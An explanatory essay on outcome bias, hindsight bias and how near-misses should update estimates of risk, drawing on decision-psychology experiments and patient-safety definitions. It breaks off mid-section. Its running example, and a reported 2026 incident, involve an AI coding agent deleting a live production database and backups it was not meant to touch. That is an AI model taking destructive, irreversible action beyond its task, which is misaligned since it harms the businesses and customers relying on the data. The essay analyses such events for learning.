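# Outcome bias and how near-misses are read as evidence of safety or danger

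## What are outcome bias and a near-miss?

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knew. A near-miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in serious harm but did not. Outcome bias matters for near-misses because whoever investigates one has to decide how seriously to take an event that hurt nobody, and the absence of harm influences that judgment. Hospitals and airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, and companies that run AI systems now face it too.

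### One deletion, two endings

In an invented case, a manager assigns an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step computer tasks by itself) to delete an old test database that the company no longer needs. The agent instead deletes the customer database, which the manager knew had no backup. The staff spend months piecing the records together from invoices and old emails.

In another version of the story, the manager, her instructions and the agent's mistake are the same, but a week earlier an engineer had copied the customer database to a spare server to try out a charting tool and forgotten to remove the copy. The engineer remembers it, and the company is running again by lunch.

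The reports on the two incidents should differ only in the harm and the cost they describe. Their accounts of the manager's decision should be the same, since she didn't know about the copy in either version. They should also list the same repairs, because the company that kept its records by accident needs a backup as much as the one that lost them.

A different verdict on the manager would have been justified if the company had kept a regular backup and she had checked it before approving the job, because she would have been putting much less at risk. That difference concerns what she knew when she decided, rather than how things turned out.

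### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose the manager had good reason to think that about one such job in 500 permanently loses live data, that losing the customer records would cost the company $500,000, and that paying an engineer to do the job by hand would cost $400. The expected loss from using the agent is then $500,000 divided by 500, or $1,000, which she accepted to save $400. Counting only money, that was a poor bet, even in the telling where everybody was back at work by lunch. If the records had been worth only $100,000, the expected loss would have been $200, and her approval would have been sound even if the records were then lost.

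A good decision makes sensible use of what the decision-maker knew about the odds and the stakes, while a good outcome is a result that people wanted. Decision analysts consider this distinction elementary. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". They also quote Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people fail to tell fortune from wisdom, or misfortune from guilt.

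Outcome bias is letting the result of a decision change one's judgment of its quality when the result adds no relevant information. The last condition is necessary because a reviewer who doesn't know what the manager knew may reasonably take the loss of the records as a hint that she ran a bigger risk than she admits. Baron and Hershey, who tested for the bias in five experiments, call facts that only the decision-maker had "actor information" and accept that an outcome can be a clue to them. But once the reviewer has the one-in-500 figure and the costs, he can learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome. If he still rates the manager lower because the records are gone, or higher because a forgotten copy saved them, he shows outcome bias. With near-misses, the concern is that people will rate a decision too highly because it turned out well.

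Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, is the tendency to overestimate how likely a result looked beforehand once one knows it happened. It distorts an estimate of probability, while outcome bias distorts a judgment of the decision's quality. Suppose a reviewer who knows the records were lost is asked what chance of permanent loss a sensible manager would have seen that morning, and he answers one in twenty. He has overestimated the risk, but he has not yet judged her decision. He may even reason correctly from his estimate: at one in twenty the expected loss is $25,000, and nobody should risk that to save $400. A reviewer who has been given the true probability cannot easily make the same mistake, but he can still show outcome bias by calling the approval reckless simply because the records were lost.

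The same person can do both. Baron and Hershey outline two routes from an outcome to an evaluation, one through the judged probability and one directly to the verdict. A reviewer who inflates the odds to one in twenty, and also lets the wrecked business harden his view, ends up harsher than either bias alone would have made him. In the other version of the story, the same two routes can lead to leniency, with the reviewer concluding that the data "were never really in danger" and that the manager's judgment "was vindicated".

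### What counts as a near-miss

The version with the forgotten copy is a near-miss. In safety engineering, a precursor is an event that begins or completes part of a path to an accident, such as the deletion here. The safety researchers Gnoni, Marais and Saleh quote NASA's definition of an accident precursor as an anomaly that "signals the potential for more severe consequences". A barrier is anything designed to stop a precursor from becoming an accident. The company had no barrier between the deletion and the permanent loss of its records.

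Harm can fail to follow a precursor for three reasons, and the example is easy to adapt to each.

- **A barrier worked as designed.** The company makes a backup every night and tests it every month, and the staff restore the records from it.
- **Someone intervened without having been assigned to.** An engineer with no duty to watch the agent glances at the activity log, sees the wrong name, and stops the job before it has removed anything.
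- **Luck.** A copy happens to exist because a colleague forgot to tidy up.

Real events often mix these. The engineer who stopped the job showed skill, but she was also lucky to look at the log when she did. A rough test is to imagine the same mistake on another day and ask whether the same thing would stop it again. The nightly backup probably would, the engineer might, and the forgotten copy can't be counted on.

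People who study or collect near-misses do not agree on which of the three the word covers. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, asked healthcare professionals, regulators and representatives of other high-reliability industries, and found no clear agreement on what defines a near-miss. The narrowest definition that matters for the psychology comes from Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), who limit the term to "chance-dependent good outcomes" in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* and explicitly exclude last-minute heroic efforts to avert a crisis. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) used a slightly looser definition in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, describing events in which chance "played a role" in averting failure, which would include the engineer with the log.

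Reporting systems usually define a near-miss more broadly. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) includes any act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not "as a result of chance, prevention, or mitigation". The US Department of Veterans Affairs' National Center for Patient Safety uses the term "close call" when harm did not follow "either by chance or through timely intervention". A recent survey of operating-room nurses in China, *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, gave every respondent nearly the same definition, adapted from the World Health Organization.

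*Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* reserves "near miss" for cases in which only a timely safety intervention prevented harm, which excludes those in which harm was avoided by luck. The forgotten copy is not a near miss under this definition, though Tinsley and her colleagues set out to study cases like it.

The Eindhoven model, a flow chart that safety researchers use to trace how an event develops, defines a near-miss in yet another way. *Making the most of near misses in general practice* (2022) adapts the model for family doctors. In its version, a dangerous situation first meets the system's defences. If they are adequate, things return to normal. If they are not, an incident begins to develop, and it becomes a near-miss only if somebody recovers the situation in time. An error that a nightly backup corrected as intended would therefore not count as a near-miss.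 The Institute of Medicine describes a similar sequence, in which the official barriers fail and a second, informal and mainly human set of barriers catches the problem. This doesn't fit easily with the Institute's own definition, which includes prevention. But its committee had a good reason to care about the informal recoveries, because it saw them as unrecorded strengths that keep patients safe every day.

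In the psychological studies, a near-miss means a lucky escape, while in a reporting rule it usually means any escape, including one where a working barrier stopped the event. This difference matters because a finding about how people respond to luck does not automatically apply when a barrier worked, and applying it there requires a separate argument.

People also disagree about how far an event can go before it stops being a near-miss. In the example the company lost a morning's work, so the second ending was harmless only by comparison with the first. Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), a definition from the US military health system, separates a near-miss, which never reached the patient, from a "no-harm event", which reached the patient but did no damage. By analogy, the deletion would not be a near-miss, because it reached the customer database. The European Union's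 NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity makes a similar distinction. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised the availability or integrity of data (among other properties) but was prevented or did not materialise, and an incident as an event that did compromise them. The customer records were unavailable until lunch, so the second ending is an incident under that law, regardless of what the engineer had on her spare server. It is still sensible to call it a near-miss with respect to the permanent loss of the records, which is what people feared, as long as one specifies that harm.

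### Actual and potential severity

Actual severity measures the harm that occurred, while potential severity measures the harm that could credibly have occurred. The two are the same in the first telling. In the second, potential severity is equally high, but actual severity is low.

Both kinds of grade appear in the National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix*, which hospital staff use to decide which events need attention first. They score each event from 1 (lowest risk) to 3 (highest) by combining its severity, from minor to catastrophic, with an estimate of how often such events happen. They grade severity by the patient's actual condition if the patient was harmed, and by the most likely "worst case" if the event was a close call. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, a plain-language version from a Massachusetts patient-safety agency,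 gives the example of a suicide attempt that staff interrupt, which counts as catastrophic because the reasonable worst case was death.

The choice between the two grades can determine the score by itself. In the matrix, a catastrophic event scores 3 and a minor one scores 1, regardless of frequency. In the database example, if the reviewers treat the second ending as a close call, they grade the permanent loss of the records, and the event may well score 3. If they decide that the morning's outage was a harm, then on a literal reading of the rule they grade the outage, and the event scores 1. Oddly, a little harm can therefore make an event look less serious than no harm at all.

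Potential severity also has a weakness, because somebody has to imagine it. People can imagine almost any slip ending in catastrophe, and words like "credibly", "most likely" and "reasonable" are meant to limit this. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, a recent framework for hospital reporting, offers a more definite procedure, which is to score the potential consequences if nobody had intercepted the event. The same procedure works when luck prevented the harm. In the case of the forgotten copy, a reviewer would grade the event as if the copy had not existed and everything else had been the same.

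In April 2026, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway, the company's cloud provider, first said it could recover neither the database nor the backups. Within days it recovered them, apparently in full, so what had looked like a permanent loss became a near-miss. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions had not covered this one, and Railway has since extended it. If the data came from the off-site copies that Railway keeps in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, then a safeguard designed for other kinds of accident prevented the permanent loss.

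The decision to give the agent its access stayed the same between the bad news and the good. The actual severity did change, but by less than one might think, because the customers had still gone without the service. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, records a 30-hour outage, along with lost reservations and customer records, and classes the case as an incident because the harm was real. Software wrote the entry's text, as the page discloses, and the later recovery makes it doubtful that the loss of records was a lasting harm.

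People can also disagree about what such an escape shows about the system. A near-miss is resilient when they see it as a disaster that did not happen and conclude that the system can cope, and vulnerable when they see it as a disaster that almost happened and conclude that the system is exposed. Dillon points out in *Close encounters* that every near-miss can be read both ways. One colleague may remember that the records were back by lunch, and another that they were saved only because an engineer was untidy.

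## How much do results change people's judgment of a decision, and when should they?

The manager in the database story deserves the same grade in both versions, and Baron and Hershey tested whether people ignore the outcome in this way when they judge a decision. In four of their five experiments, people read about a decision and the odds involved, learned the outcome, and rated the decision. The outcome added no information about the odds, so people showed outcome bias if it changed their ratings.

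### An operation with an 8% risk of death

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of heart pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Baron and Hershey chose that figure after pilot tests, to make the decision look difficult. The physician went ahead, and the operation succeeded in one version and killed the man in another. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (so clearly correct that the opposite decision would have been inexcusable).

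On average, the students gave the physician 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a success. The twenty students made 140 comparisons, rating the successful case higher in 44.3% of them and the failed case higher in 9.3%. They gave equal ratings in the other 46.4%, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. The experiment probably understates the bias, because every student saw both endings and anyone who noticed could stay consistent. The students showed no bias in one pair, where they rated a physician who ordered a worthless test equally well whether or not the patient was cured.

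Experiment 2 repeated the surgery cases with 41 students and a finer scale, from −30 to 30, and added a case in which the right decision was to do nothing. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to start treatment at once only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also raise a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 such women, 40 of the 50 with cancer would test positive, along with 190 of the 950 without it. A positive result would therefore mean a 17% chance of cancer, which is still too low for treatment, so a sensible physician would skip the X-ray.

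The students disliked that decision whatever the outcome, but they rated it −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer, although the X-ray could not have justified treating her sooner. This gap may not be reliable, since it almost vanished when other students judged the same case in Experiment 4.

Baron and Hershey also examined why outcomes affect people's judgment. One possibility is that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. After a patient dies during surgery, the risk of death may seem a stronger objection to operating than it did beforehand. They asked the students how important each argument was. When a physician made the decision about surgery, students gave more weight to the arguments for operating, relative to those against, if the outcome was good. The outcome had no such effect when the patient made the decision, or in the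 cases about tests, even though the students showed outcome bias there too. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy, and concluded that attention is at most part of the cause.

They suggest two other causes. People may learn to judge decisions by results because it usually works, and then keep doing it when it doesn't. Or people may think of luck as something a person has. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

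### Gambles with known odds

A sceptic could reply that the students were being sensible. The physician may have noticed something about the patient that the short description left out. If so, the death could be a hint of it.

For Experiment 3, Baron and Hershey therefore replaced the medical cases with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students judged 16 choices about money. In one, a man who agreed to look at a holiday property could take either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across the four pairs of cases like this, ratings averaged 9.91 points higher after a win than after a loss. The students rated the winner higher in 60.0% of 160 comparisons and lower in 11.9%.

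The students' ratings also depended on what the rejected option would have paid. When the man took the safe $200, he still found out what the gamble would have paid. The students rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300, though he received $200 either way. The average difference was 5.03 points, about half as much as for outcomes that really happened. The students rated the decision with the worse forgone outcome higher in 46.5% of 159 comparisons and lower in 13.2%.

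Experiment 4 was designed to rule out another legitimate reason for judging a decision by its outcome, that a death might suggest the surgeon was unskilled. Baron and Hershey told the students that the physician who makes the decision never performs the operation, that the odds are for the hospital where it is done, and that he knew nothing relevant that they didn't. The students rated his decision and also predicted his future competence, from 0 to 100, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. The analysis included only students who said afterwards that the outcome should not count, yet they rated the decision 2.90 points higher and the physician's future competence 3.41 points higher when the outcome was good.

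These effects are small. On the 60-point scale, the effect on ratings of decisions is less than a third of what Baron and Hershey found with the gambles. The stricter instructions may have helped keep the effects small, and so may the choice of which students to count. But the effect on predictions of competence is more worrying, because people use such predictions to decide whom to trust next.

In Experiment 5 Baron and Hershey measured that trust directly, and this time each person saw only one ending. They asked 111 students in a course Baron taught to imagine playing for $20 with a classmate who would choose for both players. The classmate picks either an ordinary deck, which both players have checked is half red, or a mystery deck, whose contents neither player knows. Both win if the next card is red. The students read about two rounds and then said whether they would let the classmate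 decide again, at various prices. Baron and Hershey compared these answers with the ones the same students gave before they knew anything about the classmate's choices.

For about half of the students, the classmate chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a loss, because a black card is a reason to suspect that the mystery deck is mostly black, but it is a mistake after a win, because a red card makes that less likely. So the classmate who lost was the better decision-maker. But of the 29 students who read that the classmate had won both rounds, 13 became more willing to hand over the decision and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The pattern was similar but weaker when the classmate started with the ordinary deck. Only one of the students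 who showed the bias gave the result as a reason, writing, "She still beat the odds."

### A larger replication

Twenty students are a small sample. Thirty-five years later, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of Experiment 1 with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. They used only the heart operation, and each participant read one of four versions: the physician or the patient decides, and the operation succeeds or fails. This between-participants design resembles real reviewing, where an investigator usually knows one outcome and cannot check his verdict against the other.

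On the original scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the patient's decision at 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's *d* expresses such a gap as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. Here *d* was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in 1988.

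The new design probably explains part of the increase, since participants had no earlier answer to repeat. Aiyer and colleagues also made every participant pass a short quiz that asked, among other things, whether the operation had succeeded. They concede that this may have drawn attention to the outcome or suggested that it ought to matter. They tested only one story, so their study confirms that the bias exists but doesn't establish how large it is elsewhere. After a failure, participants on average still thought that going ahead had been right, but they were less sure of it.

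### Reviewers with professional training

Doctors who review accidents for a court or a hospital make this kind of judgment as part of their work. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and the patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. The cases came from a study of closed insurance claims. That study relied on independent reviewers to judge whether care had been substandard, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's report *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that the injury was of the other kind, and gave each reviewer only one of the two versions.

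The anaesthetists could call the care appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge. In 15 of the 21 pairs, they judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was worse. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. All the patients came to some harm, so the study doesn't cover cases where the patient escaped injury. The anaesthetists were given no odds and relied on their own sense of prudent practice, so hindsight bias may have contributed if a permanent injury made the danger look more obvious than it had been.

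None of the studies so far shows whether good endings make people too kind or bad endings make them too harsh. Separating the two requires a group that doesn't learn the ending. Plaum, Visser and colleagues included one in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024). They asked 191 Dutch physicians, most of them in emergency medicine, to rate four cases chosen to range from excellent to poor care, and randomly varied whether a physician learned of a good ending, a bad ending or none. The table gives the share who called the care adequate in three of the cases.

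| Case, with the quality of care as classified in advance | Bad ending | No ending given | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

When the care was good, bad outcomes accounted for nearly all of the effect. Physicians who learned of a good outcome judged the care much like those who weren't told the outcome. In the chest-pain case, the pattern was reversed. Hardly anyone approved of the care without knowing the outcome, so a bad outcome could not lower approval by much, but a good one tripled it from 8% to 24%. The groups were small and the margins of error for these two figures overlap slightly, so the comparison needs repeating. If it holds, it is the most relevant comparison for near-misses, because it suggests that poor work gains approval when nobody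 gets hurt.

In the fourth case, a headache that the physician had handled excellently, knowing the ending changed neither the doctors' ratings nor how likely they thought a bad result had been. It did change their estimates of that likelihood in the other three cases. Doctors who knew that the patient with abdominal pain had fared badly put the prior chance of a bad result at 32%, compared with 15% among those who didn't know the ending. As in the anaesthetists' study, the doctors weren't told the odds, so their ratings could reflect both hindsight bias and outcome bias.

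### Moral verdicts and basketball

Results may also influence people's views of whether an act was ethical. *No harm, no foul*, by Gino, Moore and Bazerman, reports six studies in which people condemned the same questionable behaviour more strongly when it happened to turn out badly. The blog Overcoming Bias quoted what appears to be an early summary of the work. According to that summary, participants read short stories about ethically dubious acts, each with a good or a bad consequence, and judged the acts less ethical, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment when the consequence was bad.

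A follow-up paper, *Nameless + harmless = blameless* (Gino, Shu and Bazerman, 2010), reported five laboratory studies in which people's moral judgments depended on whether an act caused harm and whether its victim was identifiable. A preregistered replication of the second study, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, did not reproduce the result in its main analysis. Bazerman then wrote in February 2025 that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. In the same statement, published on the Many Co-Authors page *Nameless Plus Harmless = Blameless*, he said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies and that he never had the raw data. The failed replication doesn't refute the earlier paper, but the studies of surgery and gambling are much more secure evidence of outcome bias.

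Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret, because nobody can hold the decision fixed and change the result. Sport comes close when a game is decided by a point or two. A team that narrowly loses has usually played about as well as one that narrowly wins, so the result is weak evidence of whether the coach's plan was good. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, a study that Aiyer and colleagues cite, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) found that basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative one. A coach who wins by a point has just as much reason to look for weaknesses as one who loses by a point, but he is less likely to change his strategy.

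Results can also sway scientific reviewers. Emerson and colleagues (2010; also described by Aiyer and colleagues) sent peer reviewers two versions of a fabricated manuscript that differed only in whether the study had found an effect. The reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version. This is weaker evidence of bias, since a journal may have reasons to prefer a positive finding. Higher ratings for the methods in the positive version would be stronger evidence, because the methods were the same in both.

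### When a result is fair evidence

Calling these judgments biased assumes that people were wrong to use the outcome, and many of them would agree. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in Experiment 1 whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed a clear bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but each had rated the successes higher on average. In Experiment 4, 29 of 33 students said that outcomes should not affect the rating of a decision. Many of them admitted that they had probably been swayed, and most of those said they had hardly thought about it until asked.

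The participants in the 2023 replication thought differently. Only 44 of 705 said that they definitely or probably should not take the outcome into account. (The paper's discussion section describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, but the average answers, above 4 on a scale where 5 means "definitely yes", show that this is a mistake.) The 44 were biased too, with a *d* of 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Perhaps the 1988 students saw the problem because they had just rated the same decision with both outcomes. Most of the later participants did not break their own rule by considering the outcome, so if they were wrong, the rule itself must be wrong.

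Baron and Hershey's argument depends on who knew what. They sort the relevant facts into three classes.

- **Actor information** is what only the decision-maker knew. The manager might have heard from an engineer that the agent had confused the two databases before, and kept it to herself.
- **Joint information** is what both the decision-maker and the judge know, such as the one-in-500 risk and the cost of losing the records.
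- **Judge information** is what only the judge knows. It includes the outcome, which nobody had when the manager made her choice.

The outcome can count in judging a decision only as a clue to something the decision maker knew and the judge doesn't, such as a warning she kept to herself. Hershey and Baron returned to the issue in their 1992 paper, *Judgment by Outcomes: When Is It Justified?* A simple calculation shows how the answer depends on what the judge already knows.

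Suppose a company has 1,000 decision-makers. Half are careful, and 5% of their decisions fail. The other half are careless, and 20% of theirs fail. If everyone makes one decision, the careful half produce 25 failures and the careless half produce 100. A reviewer who knows only that a decision failed should think there is an 80% chance (100 in 125) that a careless person made it, up from 50% before he heard about the failure. Judging by results is rational here.

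Success is much weaker evidence than failure, because most decisions by careless people also turn out fine. The careful half have 475 successes and the careless half have 400, so one success lowers the probability of carelessness only from 50% to about 46%. After one failure, it takes about eight successes in a row to bring the reviewer's estimate back to 50%. He therefore has much less reason to think better of someone after a good result than to think worse of them after a bad one.

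Now suppose the reviewer has seen the notes and knows that this person took every precaution a careful person takes. If the decision fails, it is one of the 25 careful failures, and the probability of carelessness remains zero. In general, once a reviewer knows the odds a decision-maker faced and what she did about them, the outcome should not change his judgment of the decision. If he knows only some of this, the outcome deserves some weight, but less the more he knows. For example, if he was 95% sure that she was careful, one failure should raise the probability he assigns to her being careless from 5% to about 17%.

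Near-misses are easy to misclassify. Suppose the failure rates in the example refer to deleting the wrong database, and a forgotten copy is equally likely to exist whoever is in charge. The deletion then raises the probability of carelessness to 80%, and finding the copy doesn't change that, because its existence isn't evidence of how careful anyone was. A reviewer who counts the case as a success because no records were lost will apply the right rule to the wrong event and arrive at 46%. How much the near-miss should change his estimate of the hazard itself is a separate calculation.

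The three classes also help sort the evidence for outcome bias. Baron and Hershey discuss an experiment in which Mitchell and Kalb (1981) asked nurses to judge a colleague who had left a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened, which is effectively a near-miss. The nurses held the colleague more responsible after a fall. This isn't necessarily outcome bias, because a fall may suggest that the patient was restless or confused, which the colleague would have known and the nurses did not.

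The same defence partly applies to the anaesthetists and the Dutch physicians, who had to work out the risk from a written case. It might even apply to Experiment 1 if the students distrusted what they had read about the 8% risk. Baron and Hershey accept that their participants may not have believed everything they were told, but answer that doubting it without good reason would itself be a mistake. The defence fails for the roulette wheel. It also fails for the decks of cards, where the classmate had no private information to reveal. Those experiments are the best evidence that people give outcomes weight they don't deserve.

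Real investigations rarely have such clean conditions. Baron and Hershey say that outcomes are most useful when the decision-maker knew much that the judge does not, especially if she has a motive to mislead him. An investigator who has only the account of the person under investigation is in that position, and he may be right to count a bad result against her. But it is better to find out what she knew, because the more of it he knows, the less he can learn from the outcome.

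### Punishing by results

Baron and Hershey give two reasons to make punishment depend on harm, neither of which requires believing that harm makes a decision worse. The first, discussed above, is that courts and employers seldom know what the decision-maker knew, and severe consequences are a clue to negligence. The second, which applies even when they do know, is that a rule that punishes greater harm more severely may set a clearer precedent for others.

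The figures from the database story show the effect on incentives. Suppose the manager runs her own firm and must compensate the customer in full for any lost records, however careful she was. Using the agent then costs her $1,000 on average, against $400 for an engineer, so she hires the engineer. The court doesn't have to learn about the one-in-500 risk or decide what a reasonable manager would have done. The manager, who is best placed to consider the risk, has to do so before anything happens.

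This works less well if she could never pay $500,000, or if she doesn't know the risk either. It also does nothing after a lucky escape, when there is no loss to compensate, so a company that learns about its weaknesses only through claims for damages will learn nothing from the forgotten copy. Even where punishing by results is good policy, it doesn't settle whether the decision was sound, which is what an incident review has to judge. A court can order the manager to pay for a sound decision that ended badly, and reviewers can call a decision reckless even if nobody owes damages.

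Philosophers have a related dispute about blame, called the problem of moral luck. In an example from Thomas Nagel, who began the modern debate with Bernard Williams in the 1970s, a driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If he kills a child who runs into the road, he will blame himself terribly, and so will everyone else. If no child appears, he will have only minor negligence to regret. Yet he has no control over whether a child appears, and most people believe that nobody should be blamed for what they cannot control. Some philosophers keep that principle and conclude that the lucky and unlucky drivers are equally blameworthy. They explain our different reactions by the evidence a death seems to provide or by the strength of our feelings about it. Others accept that luck can affect blame, because one driver has killed a child and the other has not. Gino, Shu and Bazerman took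 the first side when they argued that a rational judgment of ethics should ignore the harm if the judge and the decision-maker have the same information. Someone on the other side could deny that counting the harm is a bias, but would still have no reason to rate the lucky driver's decision higher, since both drivers set out with the same neglected brakes and the same chance of meeting a child.

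## What does a near-miss tell you about the underlying risk?

After judging the manager, a reviewer still has to estimate how dangerous the next job is. The agent deleted the wrong database, which should raise the estimate because it suggests that the agent makes this mistake more often than people thought. The company got its records back, which should lower the estimate because it suggests, more weakly, that such mistakes do less damage than people feared. Simple arithmetic shows which effect should be larger and gives a standard for judging what people actually conclude.

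### Two chances, multiplied

An accident happens when a precursor occurs, such as the deletion of the wrong database, and nothing stops it from doing permanent harm. If *p* is the chance of a precursor in any one job, and *q* is the chance that a precursor becomes an accident, the risk of an accident per job is *p* times *q*. For example, if the agent deletes the wrong database in one job in 50, and one in ten of those deletions is irreversible, the company permanently loses data in one job in 500.

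Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the same product for AI systems and multiply it by the severity of the harm. They call the second chance "deployment risk" because it depends on whether anyone can catch a failure before the system acts on it. Their paper is theoretical and has no new data. Its main case shows how knowing the result can distort an estimate of risk. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm and a maximum loss of $500 million. They then treat the actual loss as the expected loss and work backwards to a 98% chance that the software would fail. But an expected loss is an average over all the ways the day might have gone, including those in which nothing went wrong. Even if the chance of failure had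 been 10%, the firm could still have lost $440 million. The size of the loss doesn't show how likely it was, and treating it as if it does is hindsight bias.

Splitting the risk in two helps because accidents are rare. Suppose *p* is 5% and *q* is 1%, so that the company has one accident in 2,000 jobs on average. After 500 jobs, there is a 78% chance that it has had no accident, and the chance would still be 61% if the system were twice as dangerous. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about the risk. But the company will have seen about 25 precursors, which is enough for a fair estimate of *p*. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) recommends precursor analysis partly for this reason. Statisticians have proposed several ways to estimate accident rates from such data, and Bier and Yi (1995) used simulations to compare them in *The performance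 of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*.

### Counting escapes

Suppose a company has just started using the agent and knows little about it. Its best guess for *p* is 1%, held about as firmly as if it had seen one wrong deletion in 100 jobs. For *q*, any value from 0 to 100% seems equally likely, so its best guess is 50%, held only as firmly as if it had seen two deletions, one of them permanent. (Statisticians write these starting beliefs as Beta(1, 99) and Beta(1, 1).) The company therefore starts with an estimated risk of 1% times 50%, or 0.50% per job.

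The company updates these beliefs by adding what it sees to the imaginary counts. After ten jobs, one of which had a harmless deletion, its tally is two deletions in 110 jobs, so *p* is 1.82%. It also has one permanent loss in three deletions, so *q* is 33%, and the risk is 0.61%. A job without a deletion changes only *p*, because it provides no evidence about what happens after a deletion.

| What the company has seen | *p* | *q* | Risk per job |
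|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.00% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 10 jobs, no deletion | 0.91% | 50% | 0.45% |
| 10 jobs, one harmless deletion | 1.82% | 33% | 0.61% |
| 100 jobs, no deletion | 0.50% | 50% | 0.25% |
| 100 jobs, ten harmless deletions | 5.50% | 8.3% | 0.46% |

One near-miss in ten jobs raises the risk, because it nearly doubles *p* and cuts *q* by only a third. Ten near-misses in 100 jobs leave the risk slightly below where it started, but 100 jobs with no deletions would have halved it to 0.25%. The near-misses were therefore bad news, though a manager might take the slight drop as a sign that they were good. Completing 100 jobs without losing its records gave the company some reason for confidence, and the ten deletions removed most of it.

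The first and last rows have almost the same risk, but the systems are very different. In the last row, the agent deletes the wrong database about once in 18 jobs, and the company's safety depends almost entirely on whatever keeps rescuing the data.

### When the company already knows *q*

Suppose instead that the company has no backups, but has searched its servers and found that stray copies exist for half of its databases. It knows that *q* is 50%, and a lucky escape gives it no reason to change that figure. After one harmless deletion in ten jobs, the risk is 1.82% times 50%, or 0.91%. After ten harmless deletions in 100 jobs, the risk is 2.75%, six times the figure in the table for the same events.

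If that one deletion in ten jobs had destroyed the records for good, this company would also have put the risk at 0.91%. Once it knows *q*, a near-miss and an accident are equally strong evidence about the next job. The company in the table didn't know *q*, so it would have put the risk at 1.21% after an accident, twice its figure after a near-miss. As when judging a decision, a reviewer should give weight to the outcome only as evidence about something they don't already know.

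A near-miss can also lower the estimated risk. Suppose other firms using the same agent have reported ten wrong deletions in 1,000 jobs, but not how any of them ended. The company's estimate of *p* is still 1%, but it is much firmer than before, and the company still knows nothing about *q*. One harmless deletion in ten jobs now raises the estimate of *p* only to 1.08% and lowers that of *q* to 33%, so the estimated risk drops from 0.50% to 0.36%.

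Whether a near-miss should raise or lower the company's estimate of the risk depends on what it already knew, above all about *q*. The less it knew about one of the two chances, the more a new event should change its estimate of that chance. Engineers have traditionally tended to treat *q* as settled. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, writes that the nuclear and chemical industries have long assumed that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. On that assumption, a near-miss should worry people as much as an accident would. Anyone who reads a near-miss as a sign of resilience needs evidence that *q* is low, and a single escape provides very little.

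### Which escapes are evidence about *q*?

The company in the table counted every harmless deletion as a repeat of the same trial. That is fair only if the same barrier would be in place for the next deletion and would work again for the same reason. The three kinds of escape differ in whether these conditions hold.

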